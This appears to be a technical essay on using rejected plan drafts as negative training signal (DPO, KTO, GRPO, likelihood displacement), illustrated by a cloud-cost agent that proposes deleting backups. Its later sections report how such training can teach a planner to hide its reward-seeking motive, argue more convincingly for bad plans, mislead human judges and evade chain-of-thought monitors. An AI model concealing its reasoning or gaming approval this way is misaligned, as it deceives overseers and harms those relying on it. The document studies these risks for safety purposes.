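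For a bad plan y, the KTO loss pushes down log π(y | s) with strength βλ₋σ(u)[1 − σ(u)], where u = βk − r(y). The push is strongest at u = 0, where training begins. It fades once the plan has become rare, as with DPO, but also if the plan has become much more likely than before, where DPO would push hardest. KTO may therefore do less damage with a wrong label that contradicts everything else the planner has learned, but it may also fail to suppress a bad plan that other parts of the training keep encouraging.

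A more basic problem with KTO is that it needs each draft labelled good or bad, while a rejection in the loop means at most that the draft is worse than its replacement. In the five-draft run on the cloud bill, the third draft was the best plan, and the second was at least better than the first. Labelling every rejected draft bad would discard these differences. Before using KTO, a developer should have judges decide which rejected drafts are unfit to carry out, and leave the others out of the training data.

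*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to use unpaired failures, for agents that navigate towards a goal. If an agent aims for B and ends up at C, the method trains it to repeat those actions when the goal is C. It also lowers the estimated chance that those actions lead to B, by an amount that depends on a learned measure of how close C is to B. No one has to write a reward, but the goal must be a state the agent can observe. In the cloud bill example, the goal would be a bill of $30,000. Deleting the backups produces exactly that bill, so the method would count it as a success and the test-server plan as a near miss.

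### Negative rewards

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the stored drafts. The planner writes new plans during training, and a judge or an automatic test gives each one a reward R of +1 or −1. The loss is minus the average reward:

L = −Σ_y R(s, y) · π(y | s)

In practice, the developer samples a plan and moves the weights in the direction R · ∇log π(y | s). For a bad plan, this lowers its log-probability, as in the "penalty only" column. The planner gets penalties only for plans it still writes, so the updates stop lowering a bad plan's probability once the planner stops writing it. If the developer applies the same update to stored drafts, it keeps lowering the probability of plans that the planner abandoned long ago.

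Common versions score each plan against others for the same situation. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the push on plan i is proportional to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation are over a group of sampled plans. If six of eight plans are good, each good one gets +0.58 and each bad one −1.73. If only two are good, the bad ones get −0.58. A bad plan therefore draws a stronger push when it is the exception.

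### Evidence that negative examples help

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a penalty on its own, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two small models on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round and an automatic check of the answer. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from wrong ones. They compared these with GRPO and the older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which learn from both. They also tried a mixture that kept the full penalty and gave correct answers a tenth of the usual reward.

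They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages on the MATH test set were as follows:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Wrong attempts, with a tenth of the reward for correct ones | 76.6 | 96.7 |

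Penalties alone gave nearly all the improvement on a first attempt. Rewarding correct attempts made the model's attempts less varied, to the point that it solved fewer problems than before training when given many attempts. With the other model, Qwen3-4B, learning from correct attempts alone gave no improvement, while with penalties alone it solved 94.0% of problems on the first attempt.

Zhu and colleagues explain this through the scores of single tokens. A penalty lowers the score of a token with probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), and raises the scores of other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A token at 99%, typically a piece of ordinary grammar, moves about 1/25 as much as one at 50%. The penalty therefore acts mainly where the model gave several tokens a real chance, and shifts it toward the most likely alternatives. Because this refines a model's existing knowledge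 and adds little, they recommend it for models that are already strong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first try, so its most likely alternative was often right. In the cloud case, the good plan starts at 10%, and the most likely alternative to the rejected plan is the weekly backup.

Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples matters greatly. When they paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones and trained with DPO, the model did no better than one trained by imitation, and adjusting β couldn't fully prevent a decline. A wrong solution usually contains many sound steps, and this pairing penalises them all.

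To address this, they looked for the step where a wrong solution went astray. They took eight wrong solutions per problem, had the model continue from each step several times, and estimated the chance that the best of five continuations would reach the right answer. They cut the solution off at the first step where this chance was lowest, and used the shortened version as the worse solution in the pair. Training on these pairs worked as well as imitation would have with about eight times as many problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to only doubling the number of problems.

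The two studies seem to disagree about penalising whole solutions. Zhu and colleagues used stronger models, a different objective and fresh attempts in every round, and neither study shows which of these differences explains the disagreement. For rejected drafts, it seems safer to penalise only the faulty part, which the teacher's critique often identifies. If the objection is to the line that deletes the backups, a developer can end the rejected text there so that the sensible lines after it aren't penalised.

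A newer method uses failed attempts less directly. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPO*, added a contrastive term to reinforcement learning on maths problems. A small extra layer turns each attempt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and f(y, y′) measures the similarity of two embeddings. For a correct attempt y and another correct attempt ȳ from the same group, the term is

C(y) = −log [exp f(y, ȳ) / Σᵢ exp f(y, yᵢ)]

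where the sum covers the attempts in the group, including the failed ones. Training subtracts 0.2 × C(y) from the reward for y, up to a limit of 0.5. A correct attempt thus earns less if it resembles the failures. The term doesn't itself lower the probability of a failed attempt, which is left to the ordinary reward.

Adding CLIPO to four versions of reinforcement learning raised average scores by 0.13 to 1.12 points on one set of eight tests and by 0.80 to 1.35 points on a harder set of six, though some individual scores fell. CLIPO also draws correct attempts together, so even these small gains can't be attributed entirely to learning from failures. The method assumes that successful attempts reason in similar ways while errors vary. Rationalisations may well break that assumption, since a planner that finds one persuasive argument about redundant copies can reuse it for many bad plans.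 Good plans can also differ greatly from one another, and CLIPO would reward the planner for making them more alike.

### When nobody can check the plan

All three of these studies relied on problems with a known answer. Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence from tasks that depend on judgement. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. Imitating only the preferred summaries gave no significant improvement over the starting model. The rejected summaries evidently helped, but the improvement was in how much a reader liked the text. Balepur and colleagues found that the plans people like are often not the ones that help them.

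Setlur and colleagues locate faults by scoring each continuation on its final answer, which a developer can't do without an answer key. The critique is only an opinion about where the draft went wrong. Reinforcement learning also becomes riskier, because the planner keeps producing new plans until the judge wrongly accepts some, whereas people can at least inspect a fixed set of pairs before training starts.

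The range of solutions that Zhu and colleagues preserved also loses much of its value when nobody can test the plans. Solving 97% of problems in 256 attempts is useful to someone who can recognise the correct solution, but a manager with 256 untestable plans for the cloud bill is hardly better off than with one. The quality of the first plan therefore matters most, and there penalties alone did slightly worse than the methods that also rewarded success.

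A reasonable approach is to use negative rewards for faults that a test can establish, such as deleting a table that can't then be restored from the firm's backups, and to start with DPO on confirmed pairs for faults that are a matter of judgement. For DPO, β is better set nearer to 1 than to 0.1, with a small imitation term if reviewers agree that the final plans are good. After each round, the developer can collect new drafts from the updated model so that training doesn't keep penalising plans the planner no longer proposes.

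### Drafts that stay in the visible reasoning

So far the rejected draft has been a separate text. A model that reasons before it answers may propose a bad plan, see the problem and move on, all in one output. Write d for the bad draft, c for the objection to it and y₊ for the plan that follows:

log π(d, c, y₊ | s) = log π(d | s) + log π(c | s, d) + log π(y₊ | s, d, c)

If the final plan is good and the developer rewards the whole output, all three terms rise, and the planner learns to suggest deleting the backups and then object. If the developer penalises d, the planner raises the idea less often and gets less practice in rejecting it. The developer can also leave d out of the update and train only on the objection and what follows.

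Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny models of 1 to 16 million parameters to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The model proposes a step and marks it right or wrong. If it marks the step wrong, it goes back and tries again. The researchers used GRPO and rewarded only the final answer, so a successful solution would also have reinforced the steps that the model had rejected along the way. To prevent this, they gave rejected steps no weight in the training update but still trained the model on its marks. In their experience, this helped models that had to check every step in detail. Without it, training could make those models rely too much on retrying, which made their solutions needlessly long.

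That is a reason not to reward rejected steps, but it does not show whether a penalty would have been worse. The theory in the same work suggests when it would be. In an illustration from Yu and colleagues, a model gets 80% of its steps right, wrongly rejects 30% of the right ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Checking helps here, because 93% of the accepted steps are right, and the model gets through five steps without an error 71% of the time instead of 33%. In their simplified setting, checking helps whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%. But of all its attempts, the model rejects 24% that are right and 16% that are wrong, so 60% of the rejected steps are right. A penalty would therefore fall mostly on good steps, which exclusion would not harm.

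Reinforcement learning didn't make these models better at checking their steps. Afterwards they rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, and they barely improved on numbers longer than those in training. A planner that became more lenient in the same way would let more of its own bad drafts through. The developer has to measure how often the planner rejects good drafts and how often it accepts bad ones, because its final answers can improve while its checking gets worse. Excluding rejected drafts is also harder in ordinary prose, which has no mark to show where a draft begins and ends.

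In *SAND*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) went further and trained agents to write out the options they reject. The agents worked in two text-based worlds, one of household tasks and one of school science experiments. At each step of an expert's solution, the agent proposed several actions. If the actions differed, the agent carried each one through to the end of the task, and the original model critiqued each action after seeing the result. The model then combined the critiques into a comparison that ended with the expert's choice. The agent learned to produce such comparisons by imitation alone, with no penalty on the rejected actions. In one example, an agent with an egg considers going straight to the microwave, but notes that the egg may not be clean yet and goes to the sink.

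Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.9 out of 100 after imitating the expert's solutions alone. It reached 77.2 with a DPO-style method that contrasted successful and failed attempts, and 86.0 after one round of SAND (88.9 after three). These results show that a rejected option can be useful training material when it comes with the reason for rejecting it. They don't prove that discussing bad options works better than penalising them, because SAND also had the advantage of the critiques and the results of many extra trials.

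The original model was given the action it had to recommend before it wrote each comparison, which encourages rationalisation. The trial results let it base the comparison on what had happened when actions were tried. For the cloud bill, the equivalent would be a critique written after a simulated loss of data. Without such a result, the planner might learn to list weak alternatives and dismiss them to justify a choice it had already made.

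Exclusion is better when the planner rejects the draft for a sound reason before acting, or when nobody is sure the draft was wrong. A penalty is right when the planner submits the draft as its plan, because then there is no correction to protect. It is also right when an agent acts on the draft before objecting to it, because a later objection can't undo an action such as deleting the backups.

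## When the penalty also makes the good plan less likely

DPO has to raise the final plan's probability only relative to the rejected draft's, and it can do that while lowering both. This failure is *likelihood displacement*. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training on one pair lowers the log-probability of the final plan by 5 and that of the draft by 25. Then r(y₊) = −0.5 and r(y₋) = −2.5, and the loss is

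L = −log σ(−0.5 + 2.5) = −log σ(2) = 0.127

The planner is now less than 1% as likely to write the final plan as it was before training, because e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067. The loss has still fallen from its starting value of 0.693, so by that measure training has gone well.

In a 200-token plan, a fall of 5 only requires each token to become 2.5% less likely on average. The fall may be harmless, because it applies to one exact wording, and the lost probability may go to other wordings of the same plan. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suspect that it is often benign in ordinary chatbot training, since DPO usually makes models better at following instructions.

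### Where the probability goes

Suppose the planner proposes turning off the firm's security monitoring 80% of the time. This is a bad plan that never came up in the loop, so it appears in no pair. The table lists the planner's other options. The middle column assumes that training removes the rejected draft and that the probabilities of the remaining plans grow in proportion. The last column shows one step of an actual penalty, which lowers the draft's score by 0.95 and raises the other scores in proportion to their plans' probabilities, by 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05.

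| Plan | Before | Draft removed, rest rescaled | After one penalty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off security monitoring (bad, never penalised) | 80% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| Switch off test servers, move logs (good) | 10% | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| Delete backups (rejected draft) | 5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 5% | 5.3% | 2.7% |

Even with simple rescaling, the bad plan gains 0.042 and the good plan only 0.005. With the actual penalty, both plans' scores rise, but the bad plan's rises eight times as much, so the good plan ends up just over half as likely as before.

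In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of whichever other output was most likely. The effect is stronger if the model already favours a few outputs, and stronger still if the penalised output was unlikely to begin with.

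They looked for the effect in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probabilities of all the responses they tracked fell, including the preferred responses and rephrasings of them. To find out what had become more likely instead, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability at each position in each preferred response. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Plain imitation had raised the average for the preferred responses only from −130 to −90. A planner's most likely plan is the one it favoured before training, so penalising one bad plan can make another, unpenalised bad plan more likely.

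*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, extends the analysis to other methods that use penalties, including GRPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where penalties make the model's errors grow fastest. To reduce the effect, it proposes a training method that damps movement in those directions.

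### Why similar pairs are the main suspect

Squeezing alone doesn't explain why the good plan becomes less likely under DPO, because DPO also pushes that plan's score up. If training could adjust each score in the table separately, adding an equal upward push on the test-server plan would raise its probability from 10% to 24%. In a real network, though, all the scores depend on the same weights, so training can't adjust them separately.

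Razin and colleagues found that this effect was large even when they trained models on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer to another. They tested three models, of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, and in every run the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Earlier researchers had blamed such drops on long outputs, conflicts between training examples or models that were too small. The first two can't explain these drops, because each run used only one prompt and one-word answers.

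This happens because of how a network scores words. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers and compares this with another list for each word. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has one number, which measures how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training lowers the prompt's number. Each unit of reduction lowers the score of "Never" by two and "No" by one, and raises the score of "Yes" by one. If the probabilities start at 10% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Never", lowering the prompt's number by two leaves "Yes" at 86% and "No" at 13%. The training objective still improves, because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times.

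Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024, in *Smaug*, that the pairs to worry about are those that differ by only a few tokens. Razin and colleagues tested this on two public preference datasets. They ranked the pairs by edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other), took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Edit distance didn't predict which groups would cause displacement. What did predict it was the similarity of the two texts inside the network, which they measured with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

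CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

The score is S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊. S₊ is the sum of the network's internal lists of numbers over all positions in the preferred response, and S₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If S₊ = (3, 4) and S₋ = (4, −3), the two sums are at right angles and the score is 0 − 25 = −25. If S₋ = (6, 8), which is twice S₊, the score is 50 − 25 = 25. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores.

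The second example also shows that long rejected texts raise the score. Final plans in a revision loop tend to be longer than the drafts they replace, which may give some protection. A developer who balances the lengths would lose that protection.

The leading explanation for this drop is still that the preferred and rejected outputs are too similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute the drop to similarity, though they measure it in different ways. It also notes that DPO tends to hurt performance in mathematics, where few responses are correct and lost probability is therefore likely to go to wrong ones. Good plans are probably rare too. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, instead attributes the drop to easy negatives, which are rejected outputs the model already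 ranks well below the preferred one. A planner could have both problems if its late drafts are too similar to the final plan and training keeps penalising early drafts that it has stopped writing.

### Safety training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues also produced the failure in a realistic setting. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties.

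After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", the probability shifted to the opposite response, which here was compliance. Training only on pairs of two compliant responses did the same damage.

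This is a worrying precedent for planners, because every one of those pairs had a defensible label. Cleaning the labels would not have helped.

### Late drafts in a revision loop

Leventov's loop stops when a full pass changes nothing, so its last rejected drafts are nearly the same as the final plan. In the five-draft run on the cloud bill, draft 4 switches off test servers only for teams that volunteer, while the final plan lets teams opt out. Both leave the backups alone. Training on this pair is like training on two refusals, and it could make both plans less likely and a plan that deletes the backups more likely.

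Dropping the late drafts should reduce this risk, although nobody seems to have tested it on a revision loop. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), provides the closest evidence. They divided a public preference dataset into three parts by the difference between a language model's scores for the two responses, and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. The smaller the difference, the worse the resulting model was.

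They then tried imitating the preferred responses in the closest pairs, about a tenth of the data. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs, from the largest difference to the smallest, and then does this imitation training. Llama-3-8B trained with MixDPO won 36.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 16.8% when trained with ordinary DPO. After a correction for length, the figures were 14.4% and 9.4%. Imitating the close pairs gave a better length-corrected result than discarding them.

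The benefit disappeared when Pang and colleagues imitated more pairs. With half the data treated as close, the model won only 2.6% of comparisons. They describe MixDPO as consistently better than its rivals, but on Arena-Hard, another of their tests, it won 16.6% of comparisons, while DPO with the same model won 20.4% (26.3% and 31.2% if a tie counts as half a win). Two very different plans can also be equally good, so a small difference in score doesn't mean the texts are similar. The study therefore supports removing doubtful pairs from DPO more directly than it supports removing late drafts.

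How much is lost by dropping a late draft depends on why it was wrong. Draft 4 is no great loss as a hard negative, because it isn't very wrong. The first draft, with its persuasive note about redundant copies, is a better hard negative and looks much less like the final plan. Dropping a late draft with one serious fault, such as a line that deletes last week's backups after a day, is a bigger loss, because the fault matters a great deal even though the two texts are almost identical. A developer can keep such a pair by cutting both texts off just after the faulty line, much as Setlur and colleagues shortened wrong solutions. CLAIR's good results with small revisions are another reason not to reject every close pair automatically.

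### The same failure in reinforcement learning

The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning, even though the model writes new attempts throughout training and every penalty falls on an output that is fairly likely under the current model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found it in GRPO, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had small models answer each maths problem eight times and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. They then applied a single GRPO update for one problem at a time, starting from the original model each time. For some problems, the correct answers became less likely or only slightly more likely. Without the penalties, the likelihood of most of these answers rose much more, in many cases several times as much.

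In the worst cases, the wrong answers tended to be nearly right. In one problem, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed all the primes correctly but left one out at the end and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer, including the correct steps it shares with the right answer.

Removing the penalties altogether lowered one model's average score on five maths tests from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues instead estimated how much each token's penalty would hurt the correct answers and reduced the most harmful penalties. This raised the average to 41.9, and improved scores by 0.9 to 2.4 points with other models or training problems. The 2.4-point improvement is weak evidence, because five extra correct answers on a 40-question test account for all of it.

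The problem gets worse when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. Late in training, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer, so the penalty for the wrong answer also fell on a good first step. As the correct answers became less likely, the penalties did more damage, and training collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tried.

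A planning agent has the same structure. Its good and bad plans for the cloud bill would both begin by listing the costs, and penalizing the whole record of a bad run would make that shared step less likely too. The effect should be weaker for a single written plan, because no tool results come back to put the model in unfamiliar situations.

### How it shows in training logs

The loss, the reward margin r(y₊) − r(y₋) and the share of pairs ranked correctly can all improve during displacement, so developers have to plot r(y₊) and r(y₋) separately to detect it. *ACPO* (2026) shows a typical pattern for DPO on models that handle images and text. The preferred response's reward rose briefly, then declined, markedly after about 1,000 steps, and ended near +2. The rejected response's reward fell to about −25, so the margin grew to 27. Since +2 is above zero, the preferred responses were still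 more likely than before training, but most of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely.

In the search-agent runs, the reward was misleading for longer. At first the log-probability of correct answers stayed flat while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the log-probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply and the updates grew rapidly. The reward then began to decline, and later the updates became large enough to make training collapse. A developer watching the log-probability would have seen a warning at least 60 steps earlier than one watching the reward.

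The spread of the model's choices is harder to interpret, because squeezing concentrates probability on a few outputs, but in the search agents the choices became more random before the collapse. Sampling plans for a fixed set of situations every few hundred steps and counting the good and bad ones is more useful. A reviewer can also read these samples to see whether a fall in r(y₊) is benign, with the planner only wording the good plan differently, or whether the planner now proposes something worse.

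### Which remedies work

Filtering has the best direct evidence. Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. If the same limits applied to 4,000 pairs from a revision loop, only 200 to 600 would remain. The threshold would probably be less strict for plans, since most of the refusal pairs consisted of two responses of the same kind. Calculating the score takes one pass of the planner over each text, which is less work than guessing which drafts are too late to use.

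An **imitation term** also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. The term may not be enough if its weight is small. With the weight of 0.05 from the earlier example, a fall of 5 in the final plan's log-probability adds only 0.25 to the loss. The total in the opening example would then be 0.377, still well below the starting value. The weight would have to exceed 0.11 for the change to increase the loss.

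Pal and colleagues proposed a more targeted correction, DPO-Positive, which acts only when the better output has become less likely than before training:

L = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋) − λ · max(0, −r(y₊)))

With λ = 5, the opening example has a loss of 0.974, so it would no longer count as progress in training. But a larger fall in the draft's log-probability can still offset the final plan's decline. If the draft's log-probability fell by 50 instead of 25, the loss would be back at 0.127. The strength of such a term mattered greatly when Deng and colleagues penalised falls in the probability of correct answers in the search agents. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

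Using the model's own samples as negatives should weaken squeezing, because the model doesn't find them unlikely. This isn't sufficient, since the refusal pairs and the GRPO attempts were all the models' own. Razin and colleagues even found no displacement with human-labelled pairs from other models. Ren and Sutherland tried to make the rejected responses less unlikely by training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons and Claude preferred it in 60%, though both had preferred the ordinary model before DPO. Applying this remedy to a planner means first teaching it to propose the bad plans, which is hard to recommend if the later training might fail to remove them.

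A **smaller step** is an obvious remedy, but none of these studies isolates its effect. In theory it is unlikely to help, because Razin and colleagues derived displacement for infinitely small steps, so a lower learning rate would only produce the same displacement more slowly. Stopping earlier is more promising because the preferred response's reward often rises before it falls.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss so that it stops pushing sooner. The paper first shows that the reference model π₀ in DPO's formula doesn't prevent displacement, because the same loss follows from a problem that limits drift only on the texts in the training pairs. If some text outside the pair would earn at least as high a reward, the best solution makes both texts in the pair at most 37% as likely as before.

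The SquaredPO loss replaces β with β · π₀(y | s)/π(y | s), which grows as a text becomes less likely. If β = 0.1 and the final plan keeps its probability, DPO reaches a loss of 0.127 only when the draft is about 500 million times less likely than before, while SquaredPO reaches it when the draft is about nine times less likely. In tests on Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. But a plan that is nine times less likely may still be too common. A planner that proposed deleting the backups 20% of the time would still propose it about 2% of the time.

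Leaving out the rejected drafts is the most reliable way to avoid displacement, since imitation directly makes the final plan more likely. But it also loses any benefit from the penalty. GRPO lost 1.3 points without penalties, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the rejected responses may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than imitation to unfamiliar prompts. A developer could start with an imitation term and pairs in which the two plans clearly differ, then go back to an earlier version of the planner if sampling shows that good plans are becoming rarer.

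## When the penalty teaches concealment or better wording

A planner can also lower its loss by changing what it says about a bad plan while it goes on proposing the plan. Suppose the agent with the cloud bill knows that larger savings earn it a better rating. Its reasoning says that it will delete the backups because this gets the best rating. The critic rejects the draft mainly because of that sentence. Training on the rejection could then have any of three results:

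- The agent drops the plan and proposes the one about test servers.
- It keeps the plan and stops mentioning the rating.
- It keeps the plan, stops mentioning the rating and argues for the deletion more persuasively.

Only the first result helps the firm, but the others can bring the agent at least as much reward. Suppose the reward is the share of the $10,000 target the agent saves plus the chance that a judge approves.

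| What the agent does | Savings | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backups and mentions the rating | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Switches off test servers and moves logs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Deletes the backups without mentioning the rating | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Deletes the backups with a better argument | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The agent gets as much reward for leaving out one sentence as for giving up the plan. Leaving out the sentence is probably easier to learn, because the savings reward keeps favouring the deletion. The approval gap between the two plans falls from 80 points to 20 if the agent omits the sentence, and to zero if it also argues better.

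### Pairs that reward silence

A critique-and-revision loop can produce pairs that train concealment. If the critic objects to the remark about the rating, the teacher may cut the remark and keep the plan, so both halves of the pair propose deleting the backups. When the justification comes after the plan, log π(z | s) is the same in both halves and cancels, so training doesn't penalize the plan.

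The result is worse when the reasoning comes first. Write r₊ for the reasoning without the remark and r₋ for the reasoning with it. DPO then increases

[log π(r₊ | s) + log π(z | r₊, s)] − [log π(r₋ | s) + log π(z | r₋, s)]

Training raises the second term, which is the log-probability of proposing the deletion after reasoning that doesn't mention the rating. A reviewer who compares the two texts might well approve the label because the revised text reads better. Developers can find pairs with the same plan in both halves by comparing the plan fields, and should discard any they didn't build on purpose to train candour.

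### Feedback that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the third result, better arguments for bad outputs. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a policy usually learns to score well with a reward model that predicts people's ratings. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model made for this task and once with a general one, based on users' choices between chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for a hurried human check.

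People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
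|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task's own reward model, readers did worse than chance at judging its answers. They still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not trying less hard. The model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more believable.

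Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a proxy for human approval. Those models were more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This adds to the case against rejecting drafts with a critic that judges a plan by its explanation. If the label instead depends on whether restoring the database fails, the planner can't improve it by writing a better explanation.

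The experiment had no stored drafts, and both tasks had known answers. A manager who could take a day and ask an engineer would also do better than a reader with three minutes. But developers who check a planner by reading a few of its plans are in much the same position as those readers. A detector that used the network's activations didn't help either. It did little better than chance on these models, although the method had been almost perfect at catching a deception that researchers had planted in another model.

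### Reasoning that a grader can see

A planner that leaves out its motive is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. By this definition, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without saying so. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought and RL is reinforcement learning) describes the company's earlier finding that rewarding reasoning for looking well-behaved can lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading reasoning directly.

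OpenAI broke the policy by accident. A new automated check showed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

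In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with the company. The reviewer still worried that the training could have suppressed rare remarks. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Suppose the model mentioned a hidden goal in 0.1% of those attempts and the grader penalised it each time. The model might learn never to mention the goal, without any change in OpenAI's general monitorability score. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

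Part of the argument is that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share of one may exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. The review gives the share in this scenario, 1.5% of 0.1%, as 15 in 100,000, but it is 15 in a million. The error weakens the point but doesn't refute it, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of the run.

This evidence doesn't show that it is safe to include reasoning in rejected drafts. In the accidents, graders with a different task happened to see the reasoning, and OpenAI could detect no effect on the rewards they gave. Preference pairs that include the reasoning penalise it in every example, and if the critic rejected the draft because of a revealing sentence, training penalises the information a monitor needs.

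### Training on outputs changes the reasoning too

Training still affects reasoning that is hidden from the grader, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. In reinforcement learning, a reward for the answer normally reinforces every token before it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained produced private justifications, though nobody had rewarded them for doing so. Howe and Carroll saw reasoning shift towards the habits they had rewarded.

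*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports varied results from training models to predict which of two research ideas would do better. In one run, the model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for correct formatting. In another, the reasoning got shorter and often ended up as a superficial excuse, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither idea came with a date. Two further runs kept coherent reasoning throughout. Both had started with supervised training on written-out reasoning, but so had the run that ended in excuses.

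Rewarding the reasoning as well has its own side effects. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) added rewards for two measures of reasoning quality. Concrete steps and explicit calculations became more common, but the language of the reasoning became somewhat less varied.

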